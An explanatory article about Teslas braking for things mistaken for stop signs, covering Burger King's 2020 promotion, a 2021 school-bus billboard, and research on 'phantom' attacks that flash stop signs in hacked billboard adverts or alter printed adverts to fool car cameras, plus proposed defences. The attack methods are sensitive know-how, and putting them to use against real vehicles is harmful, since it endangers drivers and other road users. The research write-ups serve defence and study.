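# Teslas braking for stop signs on billboards and Burger King's "Autopilot Whopper"

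## The stop-sign feature of 2020 and Burger King's one-day giveaway

The Autopilot Whopper was a one-day promotion that Burger King ran on 23 June 2020. It grew out of a Tesla owner's video in which the car alerted the driver that it was stopping for a traffic control and began to slow. There was no stop sign on the road, only the sign of a Burger King restaurant ahead. Tesla had released the feature responsible, which brakes for traffic lights and stop signs, only weeks earlier. Over the following year, owners filmed similar errors, including one in which a car stopped for a stop sign printed on a billboard.

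### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the person in the seat

Autopilot is Tesla's name for its driver-assistance system. It had two main parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control matches the speed of the car in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more capable package that costs extra.

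Neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving makes a car drive itself, despite their names. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Tesla now sells the latter as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States and "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Germany's transport ministry had objected to the old name because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible for the car. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had also stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing by February 2026, after the state found the name misleading.

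*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between automated driving systems, which aim at full automation within set conditions, and driver assistance, which helps with speed and steering while a human supervises constantly. The design of an assistance system assumes that the driver will notice and correct its mistakes.

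### How a camera finds a stop sign

A Tesla relies mainly on eight cameras that cover every direction around the car, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, turn the video into a representation of the scene. The relevant part is the object detector, a trained model that identifies and locates objects in a camera image.

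Engineers train such a model by giving it a large set of labelled images and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write a rule about eight sides, red paint and four white letters. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, described this as a loop in which Tesla builds a dataset, trains the network, deploys it, looks for the cases it gets wrong and adds those to the training set. In another talk, which Electrek covered, he gave the example of a stop sign half hidden by leaves, a case for which Tesla collected images.

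A network that has learned to recognize a stop sign partly hidden by a branch may need less evidence to report any sign. Detectors usually attach a score to each report, and engineers decide how high the score must be before the car acts on it. A high threshold makes the car drive past some real signs, while a low one produces more false detections, which are reports of an object that is not there or that the car should ignore.

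A missed stop sign can put a car into the path of crossing traffic. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) argued that recognising too many lights and signs is probably safer than recognising too few, but it also noted that a car that slows for no visible reason at highway speed endangers the people behind it.

### Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control

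Tesla first gave the new feature to a small group of owners who test its software. In April 2020, the company began releasing it more widely in the United States as Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. The feature was part of the Full Self-Driving package but worked on top of Autopilot's cruise control and Autosteer, which helps explain why some press reports blame Full Self-Driving and others blame Autopilot for the same errors.

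The stop-sign feature was a beta, unfinished software that Tesla released while still working on it, and it was off by default. To turn it on, owners had to put the car in Park and find the setting in a menu, according to the release notes Electrek printed. They then saw a warning, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla issues strong ‘Beta’ warning*, which ended with the question of whether they wanted to enable the feature while it was still a beta.

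From then on the feature ran whenever cruise control or Autosteer was active. It used the forward-facing cameras and GPS data, according to the manual text in Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* (2020). When the car detected a traffic light, stop sign or road marking, it showed a notice on its screen, then slowed and displayed a red line where it would stop. To continue, even through a green light, the driver had to press the accelerator briefly or push the gear selector. In its first version, the feature therefore braked for every traffic light it detected.

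The feature treated stop signs more strictly than traffic lights. According to a later edition of the manual, Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a driver can confirm early that the car should continue through a green light, but a confirmation at a stop sign has no effect until the car has stopped. If the car detects a stop sign that does not exist, the driver therefore cannot cancel the stop with the tap that works at a green light, and has to take over. Li and colleagues drove a Model Y towards a real stop sign in Wisconsin at four set speeds between 25 and 50 mph, and recorded three approaches at each. The car slowed, stopped at the red line and waited for the driver to press the accelerator.

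GPS data could not prevent the Burger King mistake because Tesla's maps are incomplete. Tesla warns in the manual that even its newest map data leaves out some lights and signs, and that the feature therefore relies heavily on the cameras. A car that relied on the map instead of its cameras would run some real stop signs.

Tesla was open about the likely errors. In the release notes, it described the feature as "conservative" and predicted that it would "slow down often at first", improving as the company learned from its customers' cars. It also said the feature might not stop for every traffic control. In the later manual, Tesla warns that the system "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly, which describes the Burger King case almost exactly. In all these texts, Tesla relies on the driver to handle such errors, and tells drivers to watch the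 road and be ready to act at once.

### The video and the advert

The original video seems to have been posted on YouTube on 10 May 2020, Business Insider reported, and it drew little more than a thousand views in six weeks. The driver comes over a hill, points out a Burger King sign at the bottom and predicts that the car will try to stop. The driver says the notice about a traffic control appears "over and over again" before the car "figures it out". The speed limit was about 40 mph. Business Insider later reported that the car began to slow and then carried on.

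The driver knew what was coming, which suggests that the car had made the mistake at this place before. The car did not complete the stop, although several retellings describe it as slowing and stopping, as does the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. One would expect this recovery from a detector that reassesses the scene as the car moves, because a distant sign fills only a small patch of the image and its lettering and outline become visible as the car gets closer.

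Burger King's advert used part of this footage. It claimed that "smart cars are smart enough to brake for a Whopper", the chain's best-known burger, and that artificial intelligence "knows what you crave". It ended by urging viewers to turn on Autopilot and stop at Burger King.

The giveaway ran from 9:00 a.m. to 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 23 June, or until the coupons ran out, according to terms reported by Teslarati, a news site about Tesla. Entrants had to post a picture or video of a "smart car" outside a Burger King restaurant with the hashtags #AutopilotWhopper and #FreeWhopper. They would then receive a code for one free burger by direct message within 24 hours, limited to one per account.

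The agency was Publicis Latvia, in Riga, which entered the campaign for the Cannes Lions (2021), the advertising industry's awards. In the entry, it estimated that more than 10 million people read or heard about the promotion in the first week and expected at least 100 million "impressions", the number of times an item appears in front of somebody. The agency extrapolated both figures from press coverage, in a document written to win a prize. The figure of over a million views for Burger King's posts is firmer, because Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported it at the time.

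### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about the error comes from owners' videos. Publicis Latvia referred to "drivers' footage" of Tesla glitches, which suggests several videos, but Business Insider and the technology site Gizmodo both trace the advert to one owner's video. Gizmodo also noticed that someone seemed to have altered the map on the car's display, probably to hide Tesla's branding and the location. Such edits are normal in advertising, but they make the advert a less reliable record than the original video.

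The giveaway could have served as a crude experiment, since it gave Tesla owners a reason to drive up to Burger King signs and film the result. Electrek found several owners who had posted pictures with the hashtags, but none of them had recreated the error, so the campaign added no evidence beyond the May video. The lack of recreations does not show that the error was rare, because the terms did not require entrants to recreate it and most probably never tried.

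The video is believable because Tesla had warned of this behaviour, and Business Insider reported in 2021 that the company had fixed the Burger King bug in a later software update. So a Tesla very probably did slow for a Burger King sign more than once at one location. Nobody has established how many other cars did so, or at how many other restaurants.

### A logo that resembled a stop sign

The sign in Burger King's video carried the company's logo, not a stop sign, though people often retell the story as one about a stop sign on a billboard. The confusion started within days of the campaign, when The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) called the restaurant sign a "billboard". Teslarati attributed the car's mistake to the logo's shape, and HotHardware's *Burger King Hilariously Capitalizes On Tesla's Autopilot Confusing Restaurant Logo* described the signs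 as circular. The logo at the time also had the chain's name in large red letters. Tesla has not published an explanation, so we can only guess which of these features caused the error.

This makes it a look-alike error, in which the network mistakes something else for a stop sign. In principle, the fix is fairly direct. The logo and a stop sign differ visibly, so engineers can add pictures of the logo to the training set, label them as something else and retrain the network. This is Karpathy's loop, and it fits with the report that an update ended the problem. But the fix deals with only one look-alike at a time.

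Teslas also mistook other objects for traffic lights. Schrader (2020) reported in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* that in October 2020 a Model 3's screen showed the round red and orange letters on two flags outside a Coop service station as traffic lights. The lights flickered between red and yellow as the flags moved in the wind. In July 2021 another owner filmed a car repeatedly mistaking a low, yellow moon for a yellow light on a highway. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, the owner said the slowing was not firm but was noticeable from inside the car.

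Nor was Tesla alone. Gizmodo's writer drew a sign with the word "SLOP" using marker and paper, and a Mazda's sign-recognition display accepted it.

### Did the offer invite phone use at the wheel?

The Next Web called the giveaway irresponsible. It said Burger King was rewarding people for documenting their Tesla slowing down at a restaurant, which meant asking drivers to take their hands off the wheel and use a phone while driving. The site acknowledged that a passenger could film instead, but noted that the two people would then have to share one burger.

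The terms do not support the charge. As Gizmodo quoted them, they required a picture or video of the car outside a restaurant, but not a moving car, an active Autopilot or a mistake by the software. HotHardware also took them to mean that a photo of the car in the restaurant's car park was enough. In its post, as Netimperative reproduced it, Burger King told people to "pull up" and share a video or picture. An owner could park, get out, take the photo and collect the code without touching a phone while driving, and the posts Electrek saw are consistent with people having done roughly that.

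The Next Web had better grounds for complaint in the advert than in the small print. Electrek also thought the campaign encouraged people to capture the same Autopilot behaviour, and Publicis Latvia later said the offer was for smart-car owners who had "the same problem". Anyone who followed the film literally would have switched on Autopilot near a Burger King and waited for the car to brake in traffic for no reason. Tesla warned drivers to be ready to correct that fault, but the advert presented it as a way to get a free burger.

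## The school-bus billboard: a printed stop sign taken for a real one

On 14 April 2021, almost ten months after Burger King's giveaway, Tesla owner Andy Weedman posted a photo of a billboard on Twitter. His Model 3 had been braking hard on a stretch of road without a stop sign, and he noticed the billboard beside it only after a few drives. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* described it as a common type of reminder to stop for school buses. The billboard showed a stop sign next to a police officer who, at that scale, would have been about 20 feet tall.

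### What Weedman filmed

Weedman followed up with a video in which his car, with Autopilot on, slows from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. Business Insider added that the car always stopped at the same spot. This is better evidence than the Burger King video because Weedman's car stopped completely, and did so repeatedly at a known place, but it still comes from one owner and one car. Weedman himself deduced that the car was reacting to the billboard, and his deduction is convincing because he knew of no other stop sign there.

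Jalopnik and Futurism blame Autopilot, while Business Insider lists the case among the errors of Full Self-Driving. The evidence best supports the car using Autopilot with Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which is a Full Self-Driving feature, so both labels are partly correct.

Jason Torchinsky, who wrote Jalopnik's article, was impressed that the car had recognised a stop sign on an unlit billboard at all. The detector correctly identified the picture as a stop sign, but the car wrongly treated it as an instruction to traffic. This depicted-sign error differs from the Burger King case, in which the car mistook a logo for a stop sign.

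That difference may explain why the two drives ended differently. A car that mistakes a logo for a stop sign can correct the error as it gets closer, but a printed stop sign only becomes clearer, so each new image confirms the detection.

### From the image to the brakes

Tesla has not explained the error, so any account of it is an inference from how camera-based systems generally work.

In the object detector's training images, a red octagon with four white letters nearly always had the label "stop sign", so the network learned to rely on shape, colour and lettering, all of which a good print has. Because a camera image is flat, a picture of a stop sign can produce almost the same pixels as the sign itself.

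The rest of the software then has to determine where the sign is, whether it applies to the car's lane and where to stop. A check here could catch the mistake, because the sign on the billboard has no post of its own, is probably far larger than a real one and is printed on the same panel as a giant police officer. But the detector can label a stop sign without using any of this information, and software that treats every high-confidence detection as a sign the car must obey will brake. If Tesla's software had such checks in 2021, they failed at Weedman's billboard.

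### The stop signs a Tesla has to accept

A rule that accepted only stop signs on posts at junctions would fail, as two talks that Karpathy gave in 2020 show. Real stop signs also hang from school buses, and construction workers wave them by hand, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, in which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarized his February talk.

In June he gave examples of real signs that a driver may sometimes ignore. A blogger's notes on that talk, *Workshop on Scalability in Autonomous Driving* (2020), mention a sign on a barrier, which counts only when the barrier is closed. They also mention a sign straight ahead that applies to a left-turn lane, while the main road curves right.

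School-bus stop signs are especially hard to handle with a rule based on context, because they have no post, can appear far from a junction, and sit on the side of a large, flat object. A rule strict enough to reject Weedman's billboard could easily reject a real school bus's sign too, even though the billboard's message was to stop for school buses.

Karpathy's team dealt with unusual signs by collecting more examples of them. The engineers noticed that the rectangles the detector draws around objects flickered when a sign was half hidden by leaves. They used the images they already had to train a model that looked for such signs, then sent it to customers' cars with instructions to send back similar images. The team retrained the main system on the tens of thousands of new examples this produced. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, quotes Karpathy explaining that Tesla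 worked on rare cases because its product was already in customers' hands and "you cannot do just 95 percent".

The same method could collect examples of billboards, but they might be harder to find. A half-hidden sign can be found because its detection flickers, but a large, clear print probably produces a steady detection. A better clue would be drivers repeatedly pressing the accelerator where the car would otherwise stop.

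### Judging distance by size

The size of a printed sign may also affect where the car stops. In August 2022, a Tesla owner who posts as Cowcumber noticed that the car stopped too early on certain exit ramps. The owner measured the signs and found those on the ramps were about 48 inches tall, compared with 30 inches in the neighbourhood, according to The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs*. Cowcumber suggested that the car treated a sign 60 percent larger as 60 percent closer.

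A large sign far away can look the same size in an image as a small one nearby. If software assumes that every stop sign is 30 inches tall, it will place a 48-inch sign at 30/48 of its true distance, or 37.5 percent too close. A car programmed to stop 5 metres before the sign would then stop 8 metres before it.

Exit ramps differ from neighbourhood streets in more than their signs, so Cowcumber's comparison cannot establish whether sign size causes the early stops. Another owner, Omar Qazi, had seen the same early stops on a city street with very large signs, which makes size a more likely cause. Other owners disagreed, saying the software positions signs by time. Tesla has not confirmed either explanation, and these cars ran newer software than Weedman's did.

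If the 2021 software did judge distance by size, it would have placed a printed sign 10 feet tall at a quarter of its true distance, because such a sign is four times the height of a real 30-inch sign. The car would then have braked much too early. Nobody has published the size of the sign on Weedman's billboard.

A car that estimates a sign's distance from its size in the image cannot use size to spot a fake, because it has already assumed that the sign is normal-sized. It would need another way to measure distance, such as how fast the sign grows in video. At 35 mph, a sign 50 metres away grows by about 45 percent in the image within a second, while a sign 200 metres away grows by less than 9 percent. A car that knows its own speed can therefore work out the distance from the growth, and the sign's true size from the distance.

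### Teaching a car to ignore billboards

Weedman expected more training to solve the problem. Tesla could collect pictures of billboards that show stop signs and label those signs as pictures. Torchinsky thought this was probably possible, but he worried that a car trained this way might drive past a real stop sign. If the sign stood in front of a billboard, it could look like part of the advert to the car's cameras.

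Whether to accept that risk depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a needless stop does harm F, a missed sign does harm M, and p is the probability that a detected sign is in force. The average harm is then pM from ignoring the sign and (1 − p)F from braking, so braking is better whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed sign is 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake even if there is only a 5 percent chance that the sign is real.

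On most streets with stop signs, M is much larger than F. The Autopian described a drive in which FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, ran an unobstructed stop sign at a busy intersection, despite a "stop ahead" sign before it. Later in the same livestream, the software failed to stop for the fold-out stop sign on a school bus. A needless stop is also easier for the driver to correct than a missed sign, because the braking is obvious, while the only warning of a missed sign is that the car fails to slow down.

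But F can be large too. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. Electrek had matched the crashes to redacted Tesla reports that suggest a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. The crashes show how dangerous a stationary car on a freeway is, but they are not evidence that a sign, real or printed, made either car stop. A stop sign is very unlikely to apply on a freeway, so a car there should need much stronger evidence before it brakes for one.

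Torchinsky's objection is strongest against a blanket rule that ignores everything inside a billboard's frame. It is weaker if the car uses more evidence to estimate p. As the car approaches, a real sign 50 metres in front of a billboard grows faster in the image than the billboard does, and usually shifts across it. A real sign is hard to tell from a printed one only when it stands close to the billboard, and in that case the car can still brake. Tesla would then accept some needless stops to avoid missing real signs.

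Maps could supply part of this evidence. Many of Tesla's competitors first use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to record where roads and lanes are. A complete map of stop signs would have given a car good reason to treat the one on Weedman's billboard as suspect. But no map can list every stop sign carried by a school bus or construction worker, so if a sign is missing from the map, the car should assign a lower probability that it is real but not automatically ignore it.

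Torchinsky suggested putting a machine-readable mark, something like a QR code, on every real traffic sign. This would help only once nearly all signs had one, because until then a car would still have to stop for unmarked signs. Someone printing a picture of a sign could also copy its code. Engineers could prevent this by putting the sign's location into the code, with a digital signature to stop forgery, but that would not work for signs that move. Researchers have also built a model that checks a sign's surroundings as well as the sign, which requires no change to the roads.

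### Other pictures on the road

Weedman was not the first to show that a Tesla would respond to a fake sign. Six months before the billboard, *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) reported that a British YouTube channel had used deliberately fake, homemade signs to change the speed limit a Model 3 recognised and to create false stopping points.

In June 2021, another owner's Tesla repeatedly detected traffic lights in the middle of the road because it was following a truck carrying them. The lights were real but weren't controlling traffic. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car never seemed to try to stop for them. So a Tesla could detect a signal without braking for it, although the video doesn't show whether the software identified the lights as cargo.

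Cars from other companies have had similar trouble. In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it in front of Waymo's driverless cars. Carr first stepped out from behind parked cars, and a Waymo stopped. Viewers objected that it might have stopped because he seemed about to walk into the road. Carscoops reported that the car stopped again when Carr repeated the test from the sidewalk. At night the results were mixed, perhaps because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

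The sidewalk test makes the shirt a more likely cause but does not prove it, since the car might also slow for anyone standing at the edge of the road. Standing in the same place in a plain shirt would help separate the two explanations. Carr thought the car might have classified him as a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, lidar would not have helped much, because a sign on a person's chest is at nearly the same distance from the car as one in their hand.

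Pictures of people can cause the same kind of error. In 2020, a video showed a Tesla on Autopilot reacting to posters of the radio host Ben Fordham on the backs of Sydney buses. According to B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian*, the car mistook his face for a pedestrian and braked.

A similar story from Britain spread in 2026. John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, said a driverless vehicle had made an emergency stop because of a bus advert for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* The vehicle had mistaken the life-size actors in the advert for people in the road, according to DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits The Telegraph. McDermid did not name the vehicle or say when it stopped. The film came out in 2015, so the event may be about a decade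 old.

Some retellings blame Waymo anyway. One is Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, even though its text says that McDermid never mentioned the company. The confusion probably came from the occasion, a press briefing about the driverless taxis that Waymo and others planned for London.

A picture can also make a car fail to stop. In 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car hit it. A vehicle with lidar passed all six of Rober's tests, while the Tesla passed three. In *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails*, Tesla Oracle objected that Rober had switched on Autopilot only moments before reaching the wall and had not shown which software the car was running.

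Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y with version 12 did not detect the wall until it was a few feet away, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with version 13 stopped by itself. Tesla Oracle, which is friendly to the company, presents this as progress. It may be, but the Cybertruck also had a newer computer, so the test cannot separate the effects of software and hardware.

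The painted wall is a different problem from the billboard. At the wall, the car has to detect a solid surface, and an accurate distance measurement is enough for that. Lidar could also detect that Weedman's stop sign was part of a large, flat panel, but the car would still have to recognize that a sign on such a panel does not apply to traffic.

### Tesla's sign handling in 2026

It is unclear whether a current Tesla would stop at Weedman's billboard. Business Insider reported a fix for the Burger King sign but did not mention one for the billboard. Neither Paul's test nor the more recent checks of how Teslas handle signs included a printed stop sign.

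In July 2026, the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Full Self-Driving over three days and about 400 km. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h sections tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Tesla did not respond to questions about the test, though in September 2026 it had published a study in which it said that cars using the system do not speed excessively.

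In both Weedman's case and the Belgian one, the camera system recognised what was on the sign, but Weedman's car obeyed a sign it should have ignored, while the car in Belgium often failed to apply a valid one. The Belgian failures may have occurred because old map data overrode the cameras, but Johanna.be's results do not establish this.

In a letter of 3 December 2025, the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla how Full Self-Driving handles disagreements between its maps and its sensors (NHTSA, 2025). The letter was part of an investigation into the system, including its Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control feature. The agency also asked Tesla to justify releasing beta features on public roads. It had received 62 complaints and had identified 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might be relevant. These concern cars that may have broken traffic rules, for example by running red lights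 or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. The letter does not list needless stops like Weedman's among the violations.

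## Experiments with stop signs flashed on a digital billboard

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had already run an experiment that Weedman could not, changing the picture on a digital screen to see how a Tesla would react. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) put a stop sign into an advert on the screen for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

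### Phantoms and why detectors accept them

The researchers call a flat image that a car treats as a real object a "phantom". It can be projected or shown on a screen, and it can depict a sign, a person or a vehicle. A split-second phantom disappears so quickly that the driver may never notice it. The researchers had in mind an attacker who hacks an internet-connected billboard. They knew of no such attack on a real road, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

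The researchers blame the way engineers train object detectors. Detectors match visual features, and a good picture of a sign shares those features with a real one. The training images show real signs but include no pictures of signs labelled as pictures, so the network doesn't learn to tell the two apart. The team found the same weakness when a widely used detector reported people pictured in an advert as pedestrians.

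*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced a dataset of night-time images with a class for billboards and other large advertisement boards, which existing datasets lacked, according to the paper.

### A projected pedestrian and 24 videos

In *MobilBye* (2019), the group first tested a simpler target, a Mobileye windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. The group used a projector on a drone to show the camera false traffic signs.

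For the first Tesla test, the researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove a Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car's display showed a pedestrian, and the car slowed to 14 mph. Nassi told Threatpost that the team had to distort the figure so that it looked upright to the car's camera, and brighten it because a road surface reflects little light.

This Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected anything solid where the figure was. The car braked anyway, so its software acted on the camera image without confirmation from the other sensors.

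The team then measured how long a stop sign has to be visible for the car to detect it. It projected 24 videos, at 24 frames a second, onto a white screen 2 metres in front of a Model X. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) each second, one frame later each time, until it had appeared in every position. In the second video it lasted two frames, and so on up to a full second. The car detected the sign every time once it lasted more than about 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

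That "every time" covers fewer trials than a reader might assume. A video whose sign lasts n frames contains 25 − n appearances, so if the team played each video once, the car saw a half-second sign 13 times and a full-second sign once. On the same assumption, the car detected all 120 appearances lasting ten frames or more, which is fairly convincing for one car at 2 metres.

A printed sign easily meets this threshold of 416 milliseconds. A car travelling at 35 mph covers 6.5 metres in that time, and Weedman's billboard must have been in view for much longer.

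### The altered McDonald's advert

For the billboard test, the researchers took a McDonald's advert from YouTube and added a stop sign to the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames, for 500 milliseconds in all. They had written an algorithm to find where in the picture a viewer would be least likely to notice the addition. They stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and powered it from another car, because they did not want to hack a real billboard. They switched on Autopilot at the start of the road. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues report in *Demo* that when the sign appeared, the car identified it and immediately began to stop.

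The researchers knew exactly what was on the screen and when, a clear advantage over Weedman's video. But a car might brake for a television in the middle of the road whatever it is showing. The car's display showed a stop sign, so the phantom was probably the cause. A run with the unaltered advert would have been a better check, but the demonstration paper reports none.

The set-up also differed from a highway billboard. The 42-inch screen was about 52 cm high, so the phantom was smaller than a real stop sign, and it stood directly in the car's path. A commercial billboard is far larger and stands off to the side. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article, the team said it could easily adapt the method to highway billboards, but it did not test this. Weedman's car later stopped for a billboard beside a public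 road, though the stop sign on it was displayed constantly rather than flashed. Both results come from Teslas running 2020 or 2021 software, and neither establishes how a current car would react.

### How Tesla and Mobileye responded

The researchers contacted both companies between May and October 2019, before the billboard test. Mobileye replied that there was no flaw. According to the researchers' account in Threatpost, the company said its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". That is a fair description of what a detector does, but it doesn't settle whether the system should show drivers a speed limit it read from a picture.

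Tesla declined to comment because the team had changed the car's internal configuration. The researchers had switched on a still-experimental stop-sign recognition system, and they left that demonstration out of their first paper for this reason. They said they had not influenced the car's reactions to the projected pedestrian or to false lane markings, which had made it steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla's objection became much weaker in April 2020, when the company released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to customers.

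In October 2020 Tesla gave the researchers a different answer, writing that Autopilot was "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver" who was ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. Even an attentive driver would struggle with a split-second phantom, because the sign is gone by the time the car brakes and the driver has no way to tell why it braked.

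Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that the attack would not work on most truly autonomous cars. "You can change an image on a billboard and lidar doesn't care," he said. This is a good argument about the projected pedestrian, where lidar would detect an empty road, but it is weaker for a stop sign on a screen, because a real sign is also a flat panel.

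Nassi answered that a car ignoring everything its other sensors don't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Torchinsky raised the same trade-off about billboards.

### A lottery advert read as a speed limit

Billboard owners can protect their screens against hackers, so the group next tried printed adverts. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) imagined an attacker who breaks into a printing company's computers and alters an advert before it is printed. They targeted the Mobileye 630 PRO, fitted to a Renault Captur.

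They first tested which features the device relied on. They drove towards a screen at about 25 km/h while projecting traffic signs onto it, some in their true colours and some in colours no real sign has. The Mobileye recognised all of them. It also recognised signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, so it evidently did not check whether a sign was in a plausible place.

The researchers then chose a lottery advert, because winning numbers printed in circles resemble European speed-limit signs. The Mobileye device does not recognise 35 km/h signs, so they changed a 35 to a 30 before printing the advert and sticking it to the back of a car. As the Renault followed that car in a closed parking lot, the device reported a limit of 30 km/h in one run and 50 km/h in another.

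The 50 is the more interesting result because it was already in the original advert, so a lottery poster on the back of a bus can cause the mistake without an attacker. Although the researchers call it a phantom, this is a look-alike error, like the one with Burger King's logo, because the lottery number only resembles a speed-limit sign. The error at Weedman's billboard was different because the car reacted to a picture of a sign.

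Nassi and colleagues describe cars slowing down or speeding up in response, but the Mobileye 630 PRO only displays a warning, and they did not test a car that changes its own speed. Like Torchinsky, they suggest putting QR codes on real signs. They admit that an attacker could get around the location check by faking the car's GPS position.

### GhostBusters

The 2020 team also proposed GhostBusters, a defence that needs only the camera. It passes each sign that the object detector finds to four small neural networks, which assess different properties.

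The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. The researchers trained it on street images with the centre blanked out, including some that had held a sign there and some that had not. The surface network receives the sign in full colour and can detect bricks or leaves showing through a projection. The light network receives only brightness, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one reflects. The depth network receives the optical flow, which is how each part of the picture shifts between frames as the car moves. A fifth network combines the internal outputs of the other four and decides whether the sign is real.

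The researchers used a committee of networks because they expected a single large network to rely mostly on brightness, the easiest clue, and to fail when an attacker got around that clue. In their tests, the single network caught 97.6 percent of phantoms and the committee caught 99.4 percent, both without rejecting a real sign. The committee took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. It also resisted eight kinds of deliberately misleading image better than any of its members did alone.

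The false-alarm rate of zero calls for some caution, because the team set the decision threshold to produce it. The test set had 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, zero false alarms could not rule out the system wrongly rejecting one real sign in about 1,700, and a car on city streets passes that many signs fairly quickly.

The researchers report that GhostBusters cuts the success rate of attacks on seven sign detectors from between 81.2 and 99.7 percent to 0.01 percent, and elsewhere that it cuts the average from about 90 percent to less than 1 percent. The starting rates agree, but "less than 1 percent" is the safer figure because 0.01 percent is hard to reconcile with the other results. A defence that misses 0.6 percent of phantoms should leave a success rate of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 percent, and one missed image in a set of 5,108 is already 0.02 percent. A different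 threshold could explain the lower number, as could mistakenly writing the proportion 0.01 (1 percent) as 0.01 percent.

### Would it have caught the school-bus billboard?

The team trained and tested GhostBusters on night-time drives and on phantoms projected onto nine surfaces, so its performance at Weedman's billboard can only be inferred. Three of the four networks would probably have had few clues to use. A printed sign does not glow, which removes the light network's main clue. Ink on a smooth panel has no bricks or leaves showing through it. A real stop sign is also flat, which is why the researchers name road signs as the exception to their depth test. The depth network might still have helped if enough of the billboard was in the picture, because a printed sign moves together with its surroundings and a sign on a post does not.

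Detecting the fake sign would therefore have depended mostly on the context network. It would have received a picture of a giant police officer with a gap where the stop sign was, and it might well have rejected that as a place for a sign. But its negative examples were random pieces of street without a sign, so it wasn't trained on billboards unless some of these happened to include them. It could also reject the stop sign on a real school bus if few of its training images showed one.

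The obvious next step would be to retrain the model on printed billboards in daylight and on unusual real signs. Most later research has instead tried general-purpose models that can already recognize a billboard.

### Language models as a check on context

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, started partly from the Tesla billboard case. They built 16 simulated drives past a billboard or poster showing a stop sign, and the simulated car stopped in unsafe places. Their monitoring system turned each camera image into a list of objects, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard", and twice a second prompted a language model to judge whether anything on the list could lead to a driving error.

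The monitor flagged 15 of the 16 pictured signs (94 percent). Two older methods, which raise an alarm when the detector's confidence is low or the image looks unusual, caught 13 and 31 percent. This fits the Ben-Gurion explanation, because a clear picture of a stop sign should not lower a detector's confidence.

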